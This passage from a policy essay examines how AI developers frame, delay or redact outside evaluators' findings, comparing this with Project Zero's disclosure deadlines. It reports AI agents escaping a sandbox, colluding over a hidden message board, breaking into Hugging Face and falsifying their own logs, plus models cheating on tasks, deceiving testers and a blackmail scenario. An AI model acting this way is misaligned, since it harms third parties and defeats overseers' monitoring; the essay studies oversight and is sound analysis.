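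The press dropped some qualifications that would have helped Anthropic and some that would have hurt it. Fortune's account of the dataset, for example, is tidier than Anthropic's. Both articles still reported that Apollo tested an early version and that Anthropic had since made fixes. These are probably the facts Anthropic most needed readers to know, since together they suggest that customers would never use the model Apollo had warned about.

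### The test Apollo did not repeat

The forum post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Apollo's advice and raises the question of what a developer should do when its outside auditors say "do not deploy". One obvious answer is to fix the model and ask the same auditors to evaluate it again. The commenter who praised the card under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also complained that Anthropic hadn't done this.

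The complaint is stronger than it may look, because testers who keep running into one glaring fault in a model have little time left for subtler ones. Some of the deception that Apollo and Anthropic attributed to excessive obedience may have had another cause, which nobody could have distinguished until the excessive obedience was fixed. Anthropic might have learned nearly as much from a second round of tests as from the first.

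Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaint directly. The closest it came was stating in the card, based on its own tests, that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. That may be true, but it replaces the outside evaluators' judgement with Anthropic's own on the point they had warned about.

METR later supplied some of the missing information in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that the released Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to the review, Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about the early version, and shared evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots and how Anthropic had responded to it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

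METR's review is useful reassurance from outside the company about the model people were actually using. But METR worked mostly from Anthropic's evidence and didn't report running Apollo's scenarios on the final model. It also thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that Opus 4 recognised tests and behaved better in them. This is the main reason to be wary of Anthropic's in-house substitute for a second round with Apollo. The review appeared in late October, five months after customers had started using the model.

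### Reports the evaluator publishes itself

METR chose how to open its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol and which result to stress, and OpenAI could not add text around that result to explain it away. The Decoder led its coverage with the model's record rate of cheating.

A developer can still weaken an evaluator's own report if it has the right to remove evidence. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The report opens with a statement that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned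 that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

On November 27, three weeks after METR's report was published, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked what the redactions were based on. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

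The letter also shows how a developer can frame a finding after the evaluator has published it. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. White called the findings serious and broadly agreed with them. He then presented the speed of progress as the reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier". Amodei may well believe this, but White still used a worrying result about Anthropic to support a policy that Anthropic already favoured.

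### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk on five occasions.

| Published | Subject of Anthropic's argument | METR on the level of risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Three significant issues, none likely to change the conclusion |
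| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or less capable models | Very low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July 2026 | Low, as a best guess | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
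| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 15, 2026 | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but had a reservation that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. Anthropic could therefore always quote METR's agreement truthfully. In the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that METR's review and an internal one both ultimately endorsed the company's assessment, though both raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. They added that they didn't endorse every concern the reviewers had raised.

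That was a fair account of METR's October 2025 review, which went through the report claim by claim. METR agreed with Anthropic on all nine ways the model might commit sabotage. It "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind them, the ones about the model's ability to hide its reasoning and its lack of stable dangerous goals.

By May 2026, METR's agreement was a weaker endorsement. METR wrote that on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. Among other things, METR objected to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about overall risk, and because Anthropic had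 counted one missing answer as a "no". If a company had announced "METR agrees that the risk is very low" after this review, the statement would have been accurate but quite misleading.

The October 2026 review was harsher still, although METR had done less work on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's feedback but none of the conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

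Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of that report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission made Anthropic look better. Readers knew this only because METR told them, and they still couldn't judge how much better it made the company look.

According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the 186-page report. So in October METR agreed with a worse rating than the one it had accepted for Opus 4.6 in March. A reader who compared only the gist of the two reviews could easily think they reached the same verdict.

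*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the topic under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Unlike most headlines, this includes both halves of the verdict. But "affirms" is a strong word for a best guess by reviewers who doubted that the report's method would have caught a higher risk.

The reviews covered different risks, and METR had much better access for some than for others, so they don't show a steady decline in Anthropic's standards. Anthropic also set the questions for the reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic had been right about the models it had in mid-July. In its own study of Anthropic's acceleration, published the same day, METR could ask how fast the company was moving in October.

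### Reviewing the original text and the revised one

An evaluator that comments on drafts can improve a report so much that the published review looks mild. METR began its first review on August 20, 2025, and Anthropic revised the report several times before sending a last draft on October 26. METR's published review covers only that draft and lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. METR notes in a footnote that an earlier version listed 6 and 17. Since some of the issues in the final version were new, more than 11 of the earlier ones had been dropped.

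One important correction concerned how much pressure Anthropic's training had put on the model's private reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep its real reasons out of that text. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. METR described this in an appendix, so someone who read only the executive summary would have missed it.

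In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of the same report. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it reviewed the February 11 version and then a revision it received on March 3. It released both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them, and recommended that readers use the first because it covered the report as METR originally received it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised text, and promised a further review if any changes in the new public version affected its opinion. It followed the same procedure in May.

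The practice keeps a flaw on the record after the developer has corrected it. Under the 2025 procedure, Anthropic could have fixed the miscounted survey answer before publication, and no outsider would have heard of it. With two reviews, readers can see the mistake, what the company did about it, and what the revision failed to fix. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the main problem, which was that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

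A developer could object to being judged on a draft, but the objection is weak for the 2026 reports because Anthropic had already published a version that readers could have been relying on. It would be more reasonable for a draft that had not been made public. If METR published its criticism of every early draft, developers would probably polish their reports for longer before sharing them, and METR would have less chance to catch mistakes like the one about training pressure.

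### How much framing lowers the loss

Framing probably lowers *L*, the developer's loss from a published finding, moderately when the finding is stark and much more when it is technical. Nobody can measure this for Opus 4, because there was no second launch with Apollo's words but not Anthropic's, but the articles give some idea. Anthropic's context contained about half a dozen points in its favour. Axios and Fortune both reported the two that mattered most to customers.

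The press is likely to drop the context when the starkest line makes sense by itself and comes from a named outsider. Readers can understand "We advise against deploying this model" without explanation, but a journalist would have to explain what a system prompt is before readers could see why "at any cost" might distort a test. The press is more likely to keep a qualification if it is only a few words long and sits inside the sentence that people will want to quote, as the bracketed "early snapshot" did. If it comes in a separate sentence, or at the end of a long one, the press will probably leave it out.

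A developer may also misjudge which line is the starkest. Anthropic surrounded Apollo's advice with context, but Axios and Fortune both opened with the blackmail. Fortune did tell readers that the scenario was contrived, but only after mentioning the engineer's affair.

Findings that readers can't understand without numbers or technical knowledge are much easier to soften. Journalists had no vivid sentence to quote from OpenAI's 1% figure for o3, for example. A developer gains most from publishing a finding in its own system card when the finding is of this kind and the evaluator publishes nothing else.

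A review of a risk report may do the least harm to the developer's reputation of the three documents, at least while the verdicts look like METR's. The criticism concerns the quality of an argument, which makes a dull headline, and it has so far always come with an agreement that the risk is low. But in October 2026, METR based its best guess that the risk was low mainly on what Anthropic's models could not yet do, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. If a later model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and Anthropic's argument is no better, METR will no longer have that reason to agree, and its verdict will be only that the evidence is inadequate.

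## Coordinated disclosure and the timing of publication

A developer that can't block a finding or choose its wording can still ask the evaluator to delay publication. Software companies have negotiated timing with outside researchers for decades. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company about a flaw privately and the two agree when to make it public.

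### The procedure in software security

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' software, publishes its rules in unusual detail. When it finds a flaw, it privately sends the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) a technical description and notice of a 90-day deadline. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and starts repairing it, sometimes with the team's help.

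Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to repair a flaw after Project Zero reports it. For example, if the vendor releases a repair on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77, which gives users 30 days to install it. If there is no repair by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.

Project Zero's 90-day deadline has narrow exceptions. A vendor that commits to a fix within another 14 days can get a grace period, but Project Zero still publishes the details by day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. If a vendor refuses to fix the flaw, it gets no further time, and Project Zero publishes the details, marked "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's response.

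In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, Project Zero tells the public that it has done so. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the disclosure deadline, but leaves out anything that would help an attacker. Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products. The notice also prevents people from mistaking the vendor's silence for a sign that no flaw was found.

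### How a deadline turns a veto into a delay

Google's researchers used to let vendors decide when a flaw became public, because they thought publishing before a repair would endanger users. In the more than ten years they worked this way, many repairs took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). If publication has to wait for a repair, a vendor can prevent it indefinitely by not making one.

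With a deadline, the vendor can't prevent a flaw from being published, but it can influence what else the public learns at that time, such as whether a repair exists. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero handled 1,927 flaws under its deadline. Vendors repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a repair. About one repair in eight came in the grace period, so vendors seem to use the time they are given. Project Zero saw one vendor's response time improve by 40% over seven years, but it is defending its own policy here, and vendors might have become faster anyway.

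The threat to publish had to be believable. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the controversy when Project Zero disclosed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after the companies missed its deadline for fixing them. Google responded by adding a grace period but kept the deadline.

A veto lowers *d*, the chance that a finding comes out, while a deadline leaves *d* at 1 and lowers only *L*, the loss when it does. In the earlier example, agreed timing cut *L* to 60 only for careful developers, who had a fix ready. Project Zero's record suggests that almost any company can produce a fix when it has to. If *L* also falls to 60 for careless developers, their expected loss is 0.8 × 60 = 48, which still exceeds the benefit of 40, so they don't invite testers. Inviting testers would remain a sign of care unless the delay cut careless developers' *L* below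 50.

### Why AI flaws fit the procedure badly

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, is much like an ordinary security flaw. The developer can often block it with a filter, and publishing it before the developer does so would help people misuse the model, so it makes sense to keep it confidential for a fixed period.

A tendency to cheat or deceive can't be patched like a software flaw. Instructing o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and Anthropic had to change Claude Opus 4's training in several ways. By the end of a 90-day disclosure period, it may be impossible to tell whether a repair has worked, because a model that no longer cheats visibly may have learned to hide it.

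But evaluators also have less reason to keep such a finding quiet. An attacker gains little from knowing that a model cheats on programming tasks, while a customer who knows can start checking the model's work the same day. If a model on sale falsely reports that it has finished a task, the problem is arguably closer to a flaw that is already hurting people, for which Project Zero allows a week.

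A flaw found in one developer's model may exist in rival models too. METR, for example, saw reward hacking in both Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's models. Project Zero normally reports a flaw only to the vendor that has to repair it, because it has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to leaks and slower repairs. If an AI evaluator told only one developer about a flaw common to several models, the other developers would hear of it only on publication, and the developer named in the report would be the only one embarrassed by a flaw they all shared.

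The biggest difference is that Project Zero's deadline puts time pressure on the vendor, while pre-deployment testing puts it on the evaluator, who has to finish before a release date the developer picks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The developer can also postpone or cancel the release, and an NDA may then keep the findings private. The two-year limit on confidentiality in one of OpenAI's contract excerpts works as a deadline, but it is eight times as long as Project Zero's and excludes trade secrets.

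### Protection for testers without an invitation

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder was allowed to look for flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this research. They knew of account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised.

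Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would commit a developer not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. The technical one would commit it not to suspend their accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if it did so by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

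Two of the proposed safe harbour's conditions matter a lot for embarrassing findings. The developer could not restrict research just because it might be against the company's interests, and it could not be the sole judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* records that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection.

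In 2025, Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which dealt with what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security holes, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system and describes how it could route reports. Meta, for example, would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and government agencies to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

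Developers have adopted the parts of coordinated disclosure that resemble ordinary software security more readily than the rest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, four of them run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company had a vulnerability reporting channel that allowed public disclosure, but OpenAI's separate form for safety incidents did not. Someone who caught a model deceiving its user with no attacker involved might struggle to find the right place to report it. Many of the researchers consulted didn't know OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

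The survey also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. With advice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built a form for sending one report to many developers and coordinating bodies. The person reporting chooses the recipients, so a developer can't stop its rivals from receiving the report.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, announced a standard legal safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it was meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

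This does not free an invited evaluator from an NDA, but it makes someone else more likely to publish the same flaw after the model is released.

### Two rivals publishing together

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on models the other was already selling. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the exercise as an encouraging recent development in outside assessment. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

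Publishing at the same time solved a problem of trust between the two companies. If one had gone first, the other could have toughened its own report in reply, or withheld it and benefited from the press coverage. Joint publication also probably made *L* smaller for each company than if its own faults had come out alone, because a customer who read that both companies' models had faults had less reason to switch from one to the other.

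In this arrangement, each company holds material that could embarrass the other, so either might leave out its harshest finding in the hope that the other would do the same. Readers would have no way to know. Competitors are expert testers with a motive to find fault, but they also have to keep dealing with each other. The exercise is therefore better as a supplement to independent testing than as a replacement for it.

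### Release dates and METR's reports

The dates in METR's list of evaluation reports follow a pattern. The table compares them with the models' release dates.

| Model | Released | METR's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 7, 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 20, 2024 | October 30, 2024 | 19 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | None |
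| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | March 5, 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | April 4, 2025 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | None |

All five same-day reports concern OpenAI models. The reports on the two Claude models came out weeks or months after release, as did the report on DeepSeek-R1, which METR tested without the company's involvement. Judging by the date on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published its summary 13 days before the card came out.

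A report published on release day is better for buyers than a later one because it reaches them while they are deciding whether to use the model. METR's report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after customers had been using the model for four months and Anthropic had already released an upgraded version.

Launch news can overshadow an unflattering finding published the same day, but the risk depends on the finding. Reporters have a reason to write about the model that day and want something other than the developer's benchmark scores. Apollo's warning about an early version of Opus 4 made a headline this way, but a dry or technical result is easier to overlook.

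A less visible drawback of same-day publication is that the evaluator has to stop working when it may not yet understand what it found. METR published its fuller account of o3's cheating in June, about seven weeks after the model's launch. A short report on launch day and a fuller one later would probably serve readers best, provided the evaluator keeps the right to publish the second.

A report tied to a launch can also go out of date. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoided this by following a schedule that didn't depend on releases. Its procedure is the closest in AI to Project Zero's, because it had a planned publication date and companies couldn't veto the public version. However, companies could withdraw beforehand, which Project Zero doesn't allow vendors to do.

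The extra time let METR test more broadly than it could in the two weeks or so before a launch. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges behind the findings, including a challenge to hack METR's own infrastructure.

### Publishing what is known about an incident

Some of the most worrying behaviour happens before a model has a release date, while the developer's own staff are using or testing it. METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The paper proposes which questions investigators should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

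The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish what the model did, whether it tried to deceive anyone, and whether it might have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for instance by searching the training data for rewarded examples of similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

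A full investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. METR expected this to take weeks or months and suggested that narrower initial investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

Early notice of an AI incident resembles Project Zero's trial, in which the existence of a flaw becomes public long before the details do. But the first news about an AI incident is often the most damaging part. Hardly anyone is alarmed to hear that a video driver has a flaw, whereas news that a developer's model broke into another company is damaging even without the transcript. A developer therefore has more to lose from an early notice than a software vendor does, and would probably prefer to wait until it could explain the cause and announce a remedy.

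Waiting is also risky for the developer, because the victim of an incident may go public first, and the developer then has to explain both the incident and its silence. The basic facts are the most urgent for the public, because other companies running similar agents can check their own systems without knowing which training run caused the incident.

### What a delay saves the developer and costs everyone else

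A few days' notice gives a developer time to brief its staff and large customers before journalists call, and costs the public very little.

A 90-day delay in publication would benefit an AI developer far more than it benefits a software vendor, because models go out of date so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 104 days after GPT-5. If METR had held back its report on Sol for 90 days from June 26, 2026, it would have published on September 24, in the month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have truthfully said that the cheating concerned an older model, and customers would have used Sol all summer without the warning. Writing Project Zero's 90-day period into AI contracts would therefore give developers much of the benefit of a veto, even if every finding were eventually published.

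The length of the delay before publication should depend on what keeping the finding secret protects. Instructions for defeating a safeguard justify waiting until the safeguard is repaired, with a fixed limit in case it never is. Evidence that a model already on sale cheats or deceives people justifies a delay of only days, because customers can't protect themselves until they know.

Holding a finding until release can be harmful, even though nobody outside the company can use the model before then. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company is using internally, long before release. For example, an unreleased model helped to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

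An evaluator that doesn't need the developer's approval to publish can set the publication date itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. If METR also announced in advance when each assessment was due, readers would notice if one was late and could ask why.

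## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals that followed

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and cooperate.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the incident. The company chose the scope, could redact their report, and published its own account on the same day. Five weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Two had worked on the company's own investigation, and one of those two had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

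### Why OpenAI let investigators in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. OpenAI went public on July 21, and people in the industry soon wanted more details. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident at a round table on July 23. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence. OpenAI reached an agreement with the outside investigators on July 29.

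By then it was public knowledge that something had gone badly wrong, so turning investigators away would have looked like hiding it. That makes the invitation weaker evidence of care than if OpenAI had made it under no pressure. But OpenAI had told Fortune that external advisers were already taking part in its review, and it could have taken the easier option of involving no one else.

### What the investigators could ask

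According to the report by Wijk and colleagues, the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, though they had planned for two. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from July 7 or later. This left out May, when agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training, and the days up to July 19, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes.

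The agreement listed seven questions. Six resemble questions in the paper METR had published the day before, and cover the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer gave OpenAI a partial excuse. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the permitted way, and an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for ways to cheat.

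The agreement left out METR's other questions, about whether an incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents might have gone further, and how the behaviour arose in training. Within those limits, the investigators could find a lot of embarrassing information about the models but very little about the people running them.

They were open about these gaps. But the redaction statement at the top of their report covers only information that was important to their conclusions, and they drew no conclusions on questions outside the agreement. A developer can therefore reduce its need for redactions by narrowing the agreement's scope enough.

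The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Although this may have been a sensible precaution, it meant the investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do if, say, its instructions changed.

### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

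The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice. It missed a large amount of data in one draft figure and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis tended to favor the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive.

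Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They thought its summaries might make the agents look more innocent than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. The first error would make OpenAI look better and the second would make the incident look more alarming, so it is hard to say which way they bias the report. A human team would have made fewer of these mistakes but couldn't have reviewed the material in the time available.

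### Three visits

OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, and the report changed a lot each time.

On the first visit, from July 29 to 31, they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got another 200 or so, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. Their first draft warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

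On the second visit, in early August, they checked how much of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent for only three messages. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

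OpenAI put together a much fuller set for a third visit on August 15 and 16. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a particular agent. They learned during this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI acted in good faith. It could have held the investigators to the original two days, or let the report be published after the second visit with a warning about missing data, which they had said they would accept. Instead, it went to some trouble to give them the material for a more damaging report. It also had a selfish reason to do so, since people who read that transcripts were missing would have wondered what was in them.

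### Redactions and edits

OpenAI returned drafts with comments four times between August 2 and August 24, and most of those rounds included redactions. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed them to publish only 30. They paraphrased some of the others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

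Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that their report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern had "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Critics of pre-publication review have long argued that an evaluator might soften a report to keep its access, but they had to infer this from incentives. In this case, the evaluators said that such considerations had played a part. Readers can't tell what the report would have said otherwise, and the changes may have been slight, since the published text is still quite critical. The influence came from the evaluators' hope of being invited back, so taking away OpenAI's right to redact wouldn't have removed it.

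### Two reports on the same day

Both reports came out on August 26. OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary on its blog, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had already read several drafts of the investigators' report, and their work informed its own report. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

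| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | No count in the blog post |
| Agents that refused | Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in | Quotes from agents that declined, with no indication of how many did |
| Purpose of the attack | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Mainly to look up solutions, though beliefs about the scoring kept many agents going |
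| Falsified records | Found in about 7% of transcripts | Not mentioned in the blog post |
| Earlier warning signs | Out of scope | A team saw some of the activity in late May |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Training had rewarded similar cheating |
| Break-in at OpenAI itself | Out of scope | Described |

The outside investigators' main contribution was figures showing that agents rarely refused, though they also described one that did. OpenAI's blog post has a passage about agents that "walked away" and others that argued over ethics, which might leave a reader thinking that the group was divided.

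Wijk and colleagues also described a more worrying motive than the familiar one of stealing an answer key. They said many of these agents already knew their tasks were impossible and wanted to find out how to make a false result look genuine.

The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on falsified records. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that models had tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but said that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate records of their actions affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. All the cases they saw were small, obvious trials. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, or only to attempts that succeeded on a larger scale. Neither party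 had the task of resolving the difference, so readers have to guess at the explanation.

OpenAI's own account was more damaging about the company's conduct. It disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and that staff had traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't been monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. It wrote that its late-August monitoring system, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That doesn't show that the July version would have caught them, but OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, and had left these tests out.

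OpenAI worded these admissions mildly. It wrote that the significance of what its team saw in May was "not apparent to the leaders" who dealt with a related outage in July. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly that an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI did concede that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

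The next day, Mowshowitz (2026) published a very different post, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. It said that readers would have dismissed the outsiders' findings as too on the nose if they had been published as fiction. It also called OpenAI's report a disappointment, with little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. On this evidence, publishing on the same day didn't help OpenAI much with its closest readers, who read both reports and used the outsiders' livelier one to show what was missing from OpenAI's.

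### Was it independent?

OpenAI said in its blog post that METR and Redwood had conducted an independent investigation. The company didn't mention that it had set the scope and could redact the result.

Critics thought OpenAI was taking credit for scrutiny it hadn't really accepted. It had picked the dates and the questions, supplied the computing, and could decline to invite the same people next time. The critics argued that few other industries would call such an arrangement independent, and that outsiders should refuse to give OpenAI the good publicity. Most directed their criticism at OpenAI and praised the investigators. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and thought legislators should impose them if companies wouldn't agree.

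A harsher objection was that METR should have withdrawn or protested publicly once it was clear that the agents' earliest coordination fell outside the agreed dates. On this view, by taking part, METR helped OpenAI look open about the incident while leaving OpenAI to investigate how the behaviour began.

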